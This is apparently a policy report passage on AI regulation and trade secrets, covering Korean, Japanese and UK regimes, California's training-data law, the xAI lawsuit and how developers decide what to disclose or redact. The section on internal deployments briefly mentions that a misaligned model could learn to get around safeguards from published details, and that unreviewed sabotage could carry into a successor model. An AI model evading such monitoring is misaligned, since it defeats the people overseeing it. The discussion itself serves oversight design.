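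The act can apply to foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market. A separate notice specifies which models need extra safety measures. In the draft described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the threshold is generally 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as California's, but a model must also meet risk-based criteria. A company whose model is just above the threshold could therefore argue that it doesn't need the extra measures.

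A developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, manage incidents and submit the results to the government. If the virology test were part of its risk assessment, the ministry might learn the score and the safeguards adopted in response. Competitors would not see that submission. Korea's freedom-of-information law also lets agencies withhold business secrets if releasing them would seriously harm a company's legitimate interests.

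The disclosures to users are much simpler. Companies must tell people when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and make clear when realistic pictures, sound or video are synthetic. A developer can do both without explaining how it built the model.

Large foreign companies must name a representative in Korea, giving officials a local contact. When the ministry set out its plans in September 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named those two companies as examples. The US International Trade Administration says the duty may also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for ignoring a suspension or corrective order.

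South Korea can fine companies for failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Officials generally order a correction first. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. California's maximum is about 50 times as high.

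The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes even these fines, so they could begin in January 2027 at the earliest. It is also postponing most investigations, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. The duties themselves already apply, because the ministry rejected calls to suspend them.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the ministry used the decree to delay the law's consequences and narrow its reach. The government also renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, which the article interprets as a shift from oversight to economic growth. That is a fair description of the first year, but a company that ignored the rules during that year would be taking a risk. The ministry has already issued guidelines on transparency, safety and high-impact AI, so it would have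 little reason to accept confusion as an excuse once the grace period ends.

### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion law in May 2025. The law, officially translated as the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), covers any business that develops, provides or uses AI. These businesses "must cooperate" with government measures, but the act sets no fine for refusing. It has no computation threshold and doesn't require anyone to file a model report.

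The government's powers are mild. It can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give companies guidance and advice. An AI headquarters, led by the prime minister and made up of the whole cabinet, can ask private companies to cooperate when it finds this "particularly necessary". The law firm Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) describes companies' responsibilities under the act as non-binding.

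Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says the government may publicly name a business that fails to meet its obligations. The act doesn't mention naming companies, but it allows the government to provide information and take "other necessary measures". A developer that sells to large Japanese companies might well prefer answering a difficult question in private to being criticized in a government announcement.

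Japan's government approved guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI on 19 December 2025, and a national AI plan followed four days later. Japan's AI act includes transparency in its basic principles but doesn't specify what developers must disclose. The act also requires the government to review it in light of international trends, so Japan could add firmer duties.

A company that shares information with the Japanese government has reasonable protection from its competitors. Japan's freedom-of-information law lets ministries withhold business information whose release would harm a company's competitive position. They can also withhold some information that a company volunteered on condition that the government keep it private. A developer should agree on that condition with the ministry before sending anything. The AI law doesn't compel developers to hand over their training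 methods, so they can leave those out.

### Why the United Kingdom depends on agreement

The UK has no general law that requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework or submit a model for testing. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation.

In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, to test and strengthen the companies' safeguards. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that AISI had written a few weeks earlier about developers giving it "deep system access". A developer might agree to such access because skilled testers can find weaknesses its own staff missed. It can also negotiate what the testers see and what they may publish.

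The public receives much less information. AISI's first public overview, published in December 2025, covered two years of tests on cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the overview identifies major trends across leading models. Readers can learn how quickly models are improving, but they do not receive the full test file for any model.

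British freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets, but officials must weigh the public interest in releasing them. A separate exemption covers information if releasing it would let the company sue for breach of confidence. The original agreement with AISI also matters here, because it can show that both sides intended the information to stay confidential.

Deep access also creates security problems. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, examines how adversaries might exploit outside access and compares the risks of different kinds of access. A tester who can only send questions to a model can leak much less than one who has its weights. Keeping a tester's report confidential does little to protect trade secrets if the tester's access makes the model easier to steal.

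Critics object that a company can refuse access. AISI also has no power to stop a release, even if it finds a serious problem. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute praised AISI's technical ability but said its work was disconnected from regulatory action.

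Ministers have not committed to changing this. In a House of Commons exchange in May, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, an MP asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, and the minister mentioned only "ongoing conversations on further policy". Another MP asked about amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill because of AI's growing ability to find software flaws. That bill covers the security of networks and essential services, and would not by itself require developers to submit their models for testing. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

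### Publication to rivals, or disclosure to a state

None of these four countries requires developers to publish the details that would most help a competitor. The greater risk is that the government, or someone working for it, misuses or leaks what developers disclose to it. This risk is highest in China, where companies must submit their keyword lists and test questions and may have to explain their training data. If a competitor later used a company's filtering method, the company would struggle to prove that an assessor had leaked it, because the competitor could also have learned it from former employees or published research.

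A government's legal powers don't reliably indicate how much it learns about dangerous capabilities. China's compulsory assessment concentrates on content, while AISI has tested models' abilities in biology and cyber security. British testers may therefore learn more about how a model could cause a catastrophe than Chinese officials do from a filing. But AISI has no power to demand access, so a developer can refuse testing or withdraw from it.

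A foreign developer also has to consider that Japan's AI law aims to make the country's AI industry more competitive internationally, and that other governments have similar ambitions. This is a good reason to share the result of a safety test before the method, and to keep training details out of both unless the law requires them. These ambitions don't mean officials will pass secrets to local companies, and Japan cannot force a developer to hand over its secrets.

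A safety-focused developer cannot read its competitors' confidential filings, whether they go to these governments or to the EU's AI Office. To learn how a Chinese or Korean rival controls a dangerous model, it still depends mostly on what that rival chooses to publish.

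## Training-data summaries and the xAI lawsuit over trade secrets

Developers disclose less about their training data than about almost anything else. California and the EU both require them to publish a summary of it, which competitors can also read. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to stop California from enforcing its law. The case is the main American test so far of whether a government can make an AI developer publish what the developer regards as a trade secret.

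### What AB 2013 requires

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly available to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. Unlike SB 53, it has no computation or revenue threshold, so a start-up with a small image generator has the same duty as OpenAI. A company that substantially modifies a system, for instance by fine-tuning it, also counts as a developer (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

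The developer must post the summary on its website before it releases a system or substantially modifies one. The duty also applies to systems released since 1 January 2022. The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or the operation of aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal agencies. It has no exemption for trade secrets.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the Attorney General to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, and the state Justice Department has requested money to do so. But when the law took effect, the Attorney General had not issued guidance on how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be, and much of the later argument is about that phrase.

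### How the EU's template compares

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a training-data summary, even if it releases the model under an open-source licence. Providers must fill in a standard form, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The table below compares this form with California's twelve topics, as listed in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*.

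| California's AB 2013 | The EU template |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets, names of other private datasets if publicly known, and a list of the main websites scraped |
| 2. How the data serves the system's purpose | Only the purpose of the web crawlers |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | One of three very broad ranges for each of text, images, audio and video |
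| 4. Types of data points | Types of content, and the languages covered |
| 5. Whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | No direct question, but the provider must explain how it respected copyright opt-outs |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Whether it has commercial licences from rights holders, and whether it obtained other private datasets |
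| 7. Whether the data includes personal information | Whether the provider trained on data from users, and from which products |
| 8. Whether the data includes aggregate consumer information | No equivalent |
| 9. Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data | Measures to remove illegal content |
| 10. When the developer collected the data | The latest collection date, and the period of any web crawling |
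| 11. When the developer first used the data | No equivalent |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | The same, plus the names of any general-purpose models on the market that generated it |

California's list is longer, but the EU form is more exact about how much detail each answer needs. A developer might satisfy California's first item by writing "public websites", but in the EU it must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. For example, a developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name every public text dataset with more than 300 billion tokens.

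The template requires a developer to list the top 10% of the domains it scraped itself, ranked by amount of content. A developer that scraped two million domains would list 200,000 of them. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so a start-up with the same crawl would list 1,000.

The European Commission kept other answers general to protect trade secrets. A developer says whether it has licensed data and whether that data is text, images, audio or video, but not who sold it. The Commission reasons that the rights holders who signed the licensing agreements already know about them. The developer can describe other private datasets in general terms if their existence is not public. It does not have to reveal the proportions of its sources or list individual works.

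The form's question on synthetic data could matter to developers that worry about distillation. If a Chinese company trains a model on Claude's answers and sells it in the EU, the company must name Claude on the form. Few companies would admit to breaking a competitor's terms of use, but a false answer would give the AI Office grounds for a fine.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs and names no dataset. It describes "trillions of tokens of textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content" from public sources, partners, users, human trainers and AI models. The data "may include personal information", and OpenAI uses "a variety of techniques" to process it. OpenAI says it first used its datasets in 2021, which cannot be true of every model because it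 released GPT-3 in 2020.

Anthropic's statement is longer, but Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that it fails to meet several of the law's requirements. Anthropic describes its data as "billions of tokens of text data, images, and multimedia content". Johnston thinks the true number is at least 10,000 times higher, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Anthropic refers readers to its system cards for collection dates, but Johnston found none in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. The statement also doesn't clearly mention the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned.

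An AI detector classified all of Anthropic's document as machine-written, which explains Johnston's title. The missing answers matter more, since the document would be just as inadequate if a lawyer had written it. Johnston still considers it perhaps the best of the three statements.

xAI posted its statement on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued, and described it as a high-level disclosure that did not reveal its trade secrets. Like OpenAI, it named broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and material from third parties. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other companies to model their summaries on OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so the first few vague statements may have set the standard for the rest.

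The EU form results in more disclosure. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a source of text. It ticks the highest range for text, images, audio and video. It also says that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the training data, and that it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work.

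OpenAI still left some answers vague. Where the form requires a list of domain names, OpenAI gives kinds of website, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". Asked whether it has commercial licences from rights holders, it ticks a box marked "Other", which isn't in the template, instead of yes or no. The instructions for the domain-name field ask for the names and suggest attaching them as a file, so it would be a weak defence for OpenAI to point out that the Commission's notice also refers to a "summarised narrative form".

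The dates don't match either. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but it told Europeans that its crawled data goes back to about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The earlier date may reflect pages that someone else collected, but readers can't tell from the documents.

Developers should also publish the EU summary no later than they release the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as the first version and dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

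A rival could learn almost nothing from the California statements. It could get a few hints from the GPT-6 Astra summary about where OpenAI is spending money, but hiring experts and training on older models' output are common practices. None of these documents reveals the data mixture, the filters or the failed experiments. A full list of domains would be more useful, because a rival could compare it with its own crawl and look for sites it had missed. The rival still wouldn't learn how much of each site survived filtering or how often that text was repeated in training.

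### xAI's complaint

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, in federal court on 29 December 2025. It made three claims under the US Constitution:

- **Taking of property.** The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without fair compensation. xAI argued that publishing details of its datasets would destroy their value as trade secrets.
- **Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI argued that California was forcing it to talk about how it builds its chatbot, Grok.
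- **Vagueness.** A law must give people fair notice of what it requires. xAI objected that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point" and that its list of topics is open-ended.

xAI argues in its complaint that "these datasets are valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. xAI warned that enforcement would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

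### Why the judge refused to block the law

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on 4 March 2026. He first rejected California's argument that xAI had no right to sue. According to PPC Land (2026), he pointed out that xAI had disclosed only part of what the law might require and clearly did not want to disclose more, and that the state had not ruled out acting against it.

xAI lost on the property claim because its allegations were too general. Bernal accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*). But xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Its complaint even acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap.

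Describing a trade secret in a lawsuit risks exposing it, but American courts can seal documents and restrict who reads them. xAI could therefore have given the judge specifics without giving them to OpenAI, and it can still do so later in the case.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a law dictates what someone must say, and few laws survive it. They are more lenient with commercial speech, which includes factual information for people deciding whether to buy or use a product. Bernal thought the disclosures AB 2013 requires were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models. In the extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he gives the example of a user who wants to know whether a model was trained on medical data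 before relying on it for medical questions.

Bernal therefore used an intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980). California must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary. An even more lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), applies to some purely factual disclosures, but Bernal noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside cases of misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI's suggestion that no consumer could use the information "strains credulity". However, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim, because evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use or that California asked for more than it needed.

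The vagueness claim failed because a detailed list follows the words "high-level summary", and xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint with no apparent difficulty. Bernal left some questions open, including which data the law covers. It refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which could include more.

### The appeal

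xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports the phrase). Bernal paused the original case in the meantime. California argued in its July brief that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

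The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supported California, although it usually defends free speech against the government. In its brief of 22 July, the Institute argued that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). It argued that AB 2013 passes that test because the law informs users and does not seem to burden xAI unduly.

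The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair, because the law's twelve topics are only a minimum. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. AB 2013 remains in force, and the court is deciding only whether to block it temporarily.

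In November, the same court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy but temporarily blocked the same programme's rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court could similarly uphold AB 2013 as a requirement for short factual summaries while leaving xAI room to object if California demands much more.

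Sokhansanj warns that a broad victory for xAI on its speech arguments would also threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law. A safety-focused developer could then be publishing its safety framework voluntarily while its rivals published nothing.

### When a disclosure law takes property

American courts usually judge this kind of property claim by three factors from *Penn Central* (1978): the economic harm to the owner, the character of the government's action, and whether the owner reasonably expected the law to protect its investment. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) shows how important that expectation can be.

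To sell pesticides, the chemical company Monsanto had to send health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It said it had spent more than $23.6 million developing the data. The EPA wanted to publish some of it and to use it when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets could be property under the Fifth Amendment, then divided Monsanto's data by submission date.

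| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law said at the time | Was disclosure or use by the EPA a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | It made no promise of secrecy | No |
| From then until 30 September 1978 | The EPA had to keep data secret if the company marked it as a trade secret and the agency agreed | Yes, if the EPA broke those terms and the data lost value |
| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could publish health and safety data and, under certain conditions, use it for competitors' applications | No |

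The data was no less valuable after 1978, but Monsanto could now read the new terms before it submitted anything, and it chose to accept them in return for the right to sell its pesticides. During the middle period, however, the government had explicitly promised secrecy and Monsanto had relied on the promise. Even for that data, the Court did not forbid disclosure, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. xAI wants an injunction rather than money, so this part of the ruling is a problem for its property claim even if it can prove that its secrets are real.

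A tobacco case helps xAI more. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston upheld a ruling that blocked the law as an unconstitutional taking. The companies had guarded their recipes for years, and the lead opinion found the public benefit of publishing them too uncertain to justify destroying the recipes' value. It also did not accept that Massachusetts could demand the recipes simply as a condition of selling a legal product there.

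That last point matters because California can argue that publishing a summary is a condition of doing business in the state. The Supreme Court weakened such arguments in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which held that permission to sell raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. In California's favor, the Court ruled in *Corn Products v. Eddy* (1919) that Kansas could make syrup manufacturers state their ingredients on the label.

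Which precedents fit may depend on how much detail must be disclosed. Massachusetts wanted something close to a recipe for each brand. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a list of datasets in order of size. A statement that Grok trained on public web pages, licensed material and user data is less specific, like listing "flavourings" on a packet.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, similarly argues that if xAI has invented a better way of filtering data, it can disclose that it filters its data without revealing the method. Hattingh also doubts that xAI could reasonably have expected permanent secrecy, since the industry was new and regulation was likely to follow. xAI's best reply is that AB 2013 covers models released before the law existed, when the company could not have taken its requirements into account.

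Under *Monsanto*, the laws that legislators pass now also affect what companies can later claim. A developer that assembles a dataset today knows about AB 2013 and will find it hard to claim that the law was a surprise. But SB 53 expressly lets developers redact trade secrets from their safety documents. If California removed that right in ten years, developers could argue that they had relied on it, as Monsanto relied on the EPA's promise. A legislature could state in the law now that the protection may change for future models, which would be much easier than withdrawing it after companies had spent billions of dollars relying on it.

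### How EU law weighs a secret against an explanation

The EU Court of Justice treated a trade secret differently in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the credit-scoring judgment that Gauci cited in criticising the AI Act. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her finances as too weak. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the rating, to explain it. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy.

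The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had used her personal data to reach the result. Showing how different data about her would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the company believes that a full explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' rights and decides how much she may see. Austria could not settle the question in advance with a rule that trade secrets normally override the right to an explanation.

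This procedure avoids the problem xAI had in California, where it wanted protection for secrets it had not described, because someone independent sees the actual information before deciding. But it is slow and handles one case at a time, so it suits a customer who wants to know why a computer refused her credit better than it suits millions of people who might want to know what a chatbot was trained on. The ruling does not give the public a right to see training data. For public summaries, the Commission itself weighed trade secrets against disclosure when it wrote the template, and developers and readers both have to accept the result.

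### Whether the summaries inform anyone

Johnston argues that readers could have guessed most of what the California statements contain. For example, it was already well known that Anthropic trains on web pages and buys data. He also thinks AB 2013 requires some of the wrong information. Developers must disclose when they first used a dataset, but not whether it contained information about biological weapons or questions from the tests used to evaluate the model.

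Those omissions matter for safety. In the earlier virology example, a reader would want to know whether the developer had removed dangerous laboratory protocols from the data, and whether the test questions had leaked into it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and that outsiders cannot tell whether companies have done it. That is a good reason to want disclosure, but AB 2013 only requires a developer to say whether and why it cleaned the data, so a developer can comply without saying whether it removed the dangerous material.

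Supporters reply that the summaries help people who know what to look for. Hattingh notes that collection dates can show where a model's knowledge is out of date, and that information about sources can help researchers look for bias or deliberately poisoned data. A newspaper could search a list of scraped domains for its own, then check whether the developer had ignored its opt-out. An illustrator could learn which source and years to investigate, although neither law requires a list of individual works.

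Most of these benefits depend on details that the published summaries leave out. For example, OpenAI describes some sources only as "community and general-interest sites", so readers cannot search for a newspaper's domain. The EU template is therefore easier to defend than the way companies have used it so far, and the AI Office can demand corrections.

Sokhansanj points out that if California's Attorney General accepts statements as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would make it lose a trade secret. Accepting vague summaries would therefore make the law easier to defend in court, but less useful to readers. If the state required dataset names instead, the summaries would be more useful, but xAI's claims would be stronger.

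The European Commission recommends that when a developer's list leaves out a website, the developer voluntarily tell the site's rights holder, on request, whether it scraped the site and trained on the content. A photographer could then find out about one domain without the developer revealing the whole dataset to competitors. But developers may resist even this. In December 2025 an OpenAI lawyer urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). Developers are probably more worried about lawsuits from rights holders than about trade secrets here, because an answer about one site reveals very little to competitors.

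## Choosing what to publish, summarise, delay or redact

The EU's training-data form specifies what developers should answer. They have more choice in safety frameworks and model reports, so one company may cover a safeguard in a sentence and another in ten pages. Rivals could usually exploit only some of the facts in a document. A developer can therefore disclose more, with less risk to its trade secrets, by deciding item by item instead of treating the whole document as public or confidential.

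### Five ways to treat an item

The table applies five treatments to the virology test from earlier sections.

| Treatment | When it suits | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Outsiders need the fact and rivals gain little from it | The threshold, the model's score, the virologists' score and the safeguards added | A bad result may cost sales or invite lawsuits |
| Give a range or a normalised figure | The size or trend matters, but the exact number reveals spending or methods | The computing used to draw out the model's best answers | A range can hide a result that is close to a limit |
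| Publish later | The secret will soon lose its value | A flaw in a safeguard that the company is still fixing | Readers may learn the fact too late to act on it |
| Share only with a regulator or evaluator | Somebody should check the item, but publication would help attackers or rivals | The questions and the grading method | The public has to trust whoever saw it |
| Withhold | The item has no bearing on the safety claim | The price of the laboratory time used to write the questions | The company may misjudge what has a bearing |

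A normalised figure gives a quantity relative to a base instead of in absolute terms. OpenAI used this approach in its GPT-4 report, setting the model's own training computation at 1.

The law limits some of these choices. California's SB 53 requires a model report by the time of release, so a developer can delay only material that goes beyond the legal minimum. In the EU, a developer can withhold its model's architecture from the public but not from the AI Office.

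### Disclosing how a company uses its own models

The choice is hardest for models a company uses for its own research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both cover internal use without specifying what information to report, and proposes a list of questions in four categories.

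They define an internally deployed model as one used for "privileged tasks", such as doing AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. A model can therefore count even if the public can use it. Other researchers count only models that nobody outside the company can use, but that definition would leave out a public model that also writes the code for its successor.

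| Category | What the developer would disclose | Risk of disclosing it | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, their scores on a few tests of AI research skill, and their share of internal computing | Rivals learn about research strategy or a coming model, and may speed up their own work | Tell regulators first and publish after a short delay; give computing as a normalised or high-level figure |
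| Usage | The tasks models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work people review | Rivals learn about workflows and new uses; the public may object to high autonomy | Publish a general description and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, other safeguards, and how the company has tried to defeat them | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to get around a safeguard | Publish how the company trains models to behave, but share details of safeguards through secure channels |
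| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how the company handles incidents | Weak procedures embarrass the company, which may then avoid examining itself closely | Publish a summary and allow confidential outside reviews |

Many of these risks have nothing to do with trade secrets. Weak procedures for handling incidents would embarrass a company, but few rivals would want to copy them. Charnock and colleagues admit that no summary can fully remove this risk, because a regulator may still dislike what it finds. They argue that developers still benefit from finding a weakness before it causes an accident. That is true if a company intends to fix the weakness, but a company that doesn't intend to fix it has a reason to keep its description general.

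For companies unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it sees some?
- How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public models in the areas that matter?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

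The last question is the most revealing, because an error or act of sabotage that nobody reviews could carry over into the next model. Developers might also be least willing to answer it publicly. The paper's main text describes all four as low in risk and burden, but an appendix notes that the review figure might expose gaps in oversight and could be better suited to private reports.

Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. A separate periodic report would cover more than a system card, which a company publishes only when it releases a model. A developer could save work by adapting the confidential summary it already sends to California.

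The proposal's main weakness is that it calls for a "high-level summary" in nearly every category. California's training-data law uses almost the same phrase, and OpenAI met it with five short paragraphs. A summary is useful only if someone specifies what it must contain, which is easiest when the required information is a number.

### From a computing log to a published figure

One question in the capabilities category is what share of internal inference runs on internally deployed models. Inference means running a trained model. The answer would be an average over the month before publication.

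A developer first needs a record of its computing. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a suitable log in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, though they designed it to check whether companies were slowing down their research. Each entry lists the type of work, user, model, data, chip type and chip-hours. The entries are very sensitive because they contain the names of unreleased models and training files.

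Chip-hours on different chips are not equal, so the company has to convert them. Suppose that an hour on a newer chip does 2.5 times as much work as an hour on an older one, and that October's log shows the following, in millions of hours:

| Internal inference in October | Older chips | Newer chips | Total in older-chip hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models doing privileged tasks | 4 | 8 | 4 + (8 × 2.5) = 24 |
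| Models doing other work, such as drafting emails | 6 | 0.8 | 6 + (0.8 × 2.5) = 8 |
| All internal inference | 10 | 8.8 | 32 |

The share is 24 ÷ 32, or 75%. If the company had added up the hours, it would have reported 12 ÷ 18.8, or 64%. It should therefore publish its conversion method in general terms, because otherwise a later change of method could look like a change in its research.

The share alone can also mislead readers. Suppose that in July the same models used 12 million hours out of 16 million. The share was 75% then too, although the amount of computing has since doubled. The company can show this growth without revealing how many chips it has by publishing an index, with July set at 100 and October at 200.

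The company could then divide the information like this:

- **An outside evaluator** sees the log, or a random sample of it, and the rules for deciding which tasks are privileged.
- **A regulator** receives the totals of 24 million and 32 million hours, the July figures and the method.
- **The public** reads that internally deployed models accounted for about 75% of internal inference in October, and that the computing they used had doubled since July.

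Before publishing, the company should check what a rival could work out by combining its figures with those already public. If it has already announced its total internal inference, anyone can multiply that total by 75% to recover the number it meant to hide. Charnock and colleagues add that news of a sharp increase could push competitors to speed up their own automated research. In that case, they would have the company give the figure only to regulators or outsiders bound by a confidentiality agreement.

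A company that prefers to publish a range should set the bands before it has the result. Otherwise, it can describe 79.6% as "below 80%", which is accurate but hides how close the figure is to the limit.

The result also depends on how the company classifies its work. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

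At least one developer has published figures like these. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company gave a single percentage for the research that Claude leads. A rival can learn from that percentage how far Anthropic has automated its research, but not how to automate its own.

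### What the state laws allow developers to redact

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It must also keep the redacted text for five years.

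Readers learn almost nothing from a note that reads only "Redacted: trade secret." A more useful note might read: "We have removed two sentences on how we generate test questions, because a competitor could copy the method. The sentences do not affect the score or the threshold." Readers can then see why the text was removed and which part of the safety claim they cannot check, without learning the secret.

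The duty to explain applies only when a developer redacts something, so a document without redactions may disclose less than one with them. For example, a company that writes "we conduct appropriate testing" has redacted nothing and owes no explanation, even if it has left out more than a competitor that published ten pages with two marked redactions.

California's SB 53 gives no official a specific right to demand the unredacted text, though the Attorney General can seek documents in an investigation or lawsuit. According to Hattingh, the 2025 drafts in New York, Michigan and Illinois would have let the attorney general request it, and New York's draft gave its homeland security division the same right. Those drafts are a poor guide to current law, because New York later rewrote its RAISE Act largely on California's model and Illinois enacted S.B. 315 in 2026. Both acts let developers redact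 trade secrets. A developer covered by the California, New York and Illinois laws should keep the full text and a dated reason for each redaction, ready to hand over.

### When a supplier's contract limits disclosure

Some of the secrets in a safety document belong to third parties. Developers license data from publishers and specialist companies, and the contracts usually forbid them to reveal confidential details. Martinez, in the *American University Business Law Review*, identifies several ways these contracts can conflict with SB 53.

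The trade secret ground for redaction covers "the frontier developer's trade secrets", not a supplier's. A developer could argue that it must redact a supplier's information to comply with other laws, such as trade secret law, but Martinez considers it unclear what justification would be enough. The right to redact applies only to published documents, so a developer presumably cannot redact a supplier's information in the risk summaries it sends to California in confidence.

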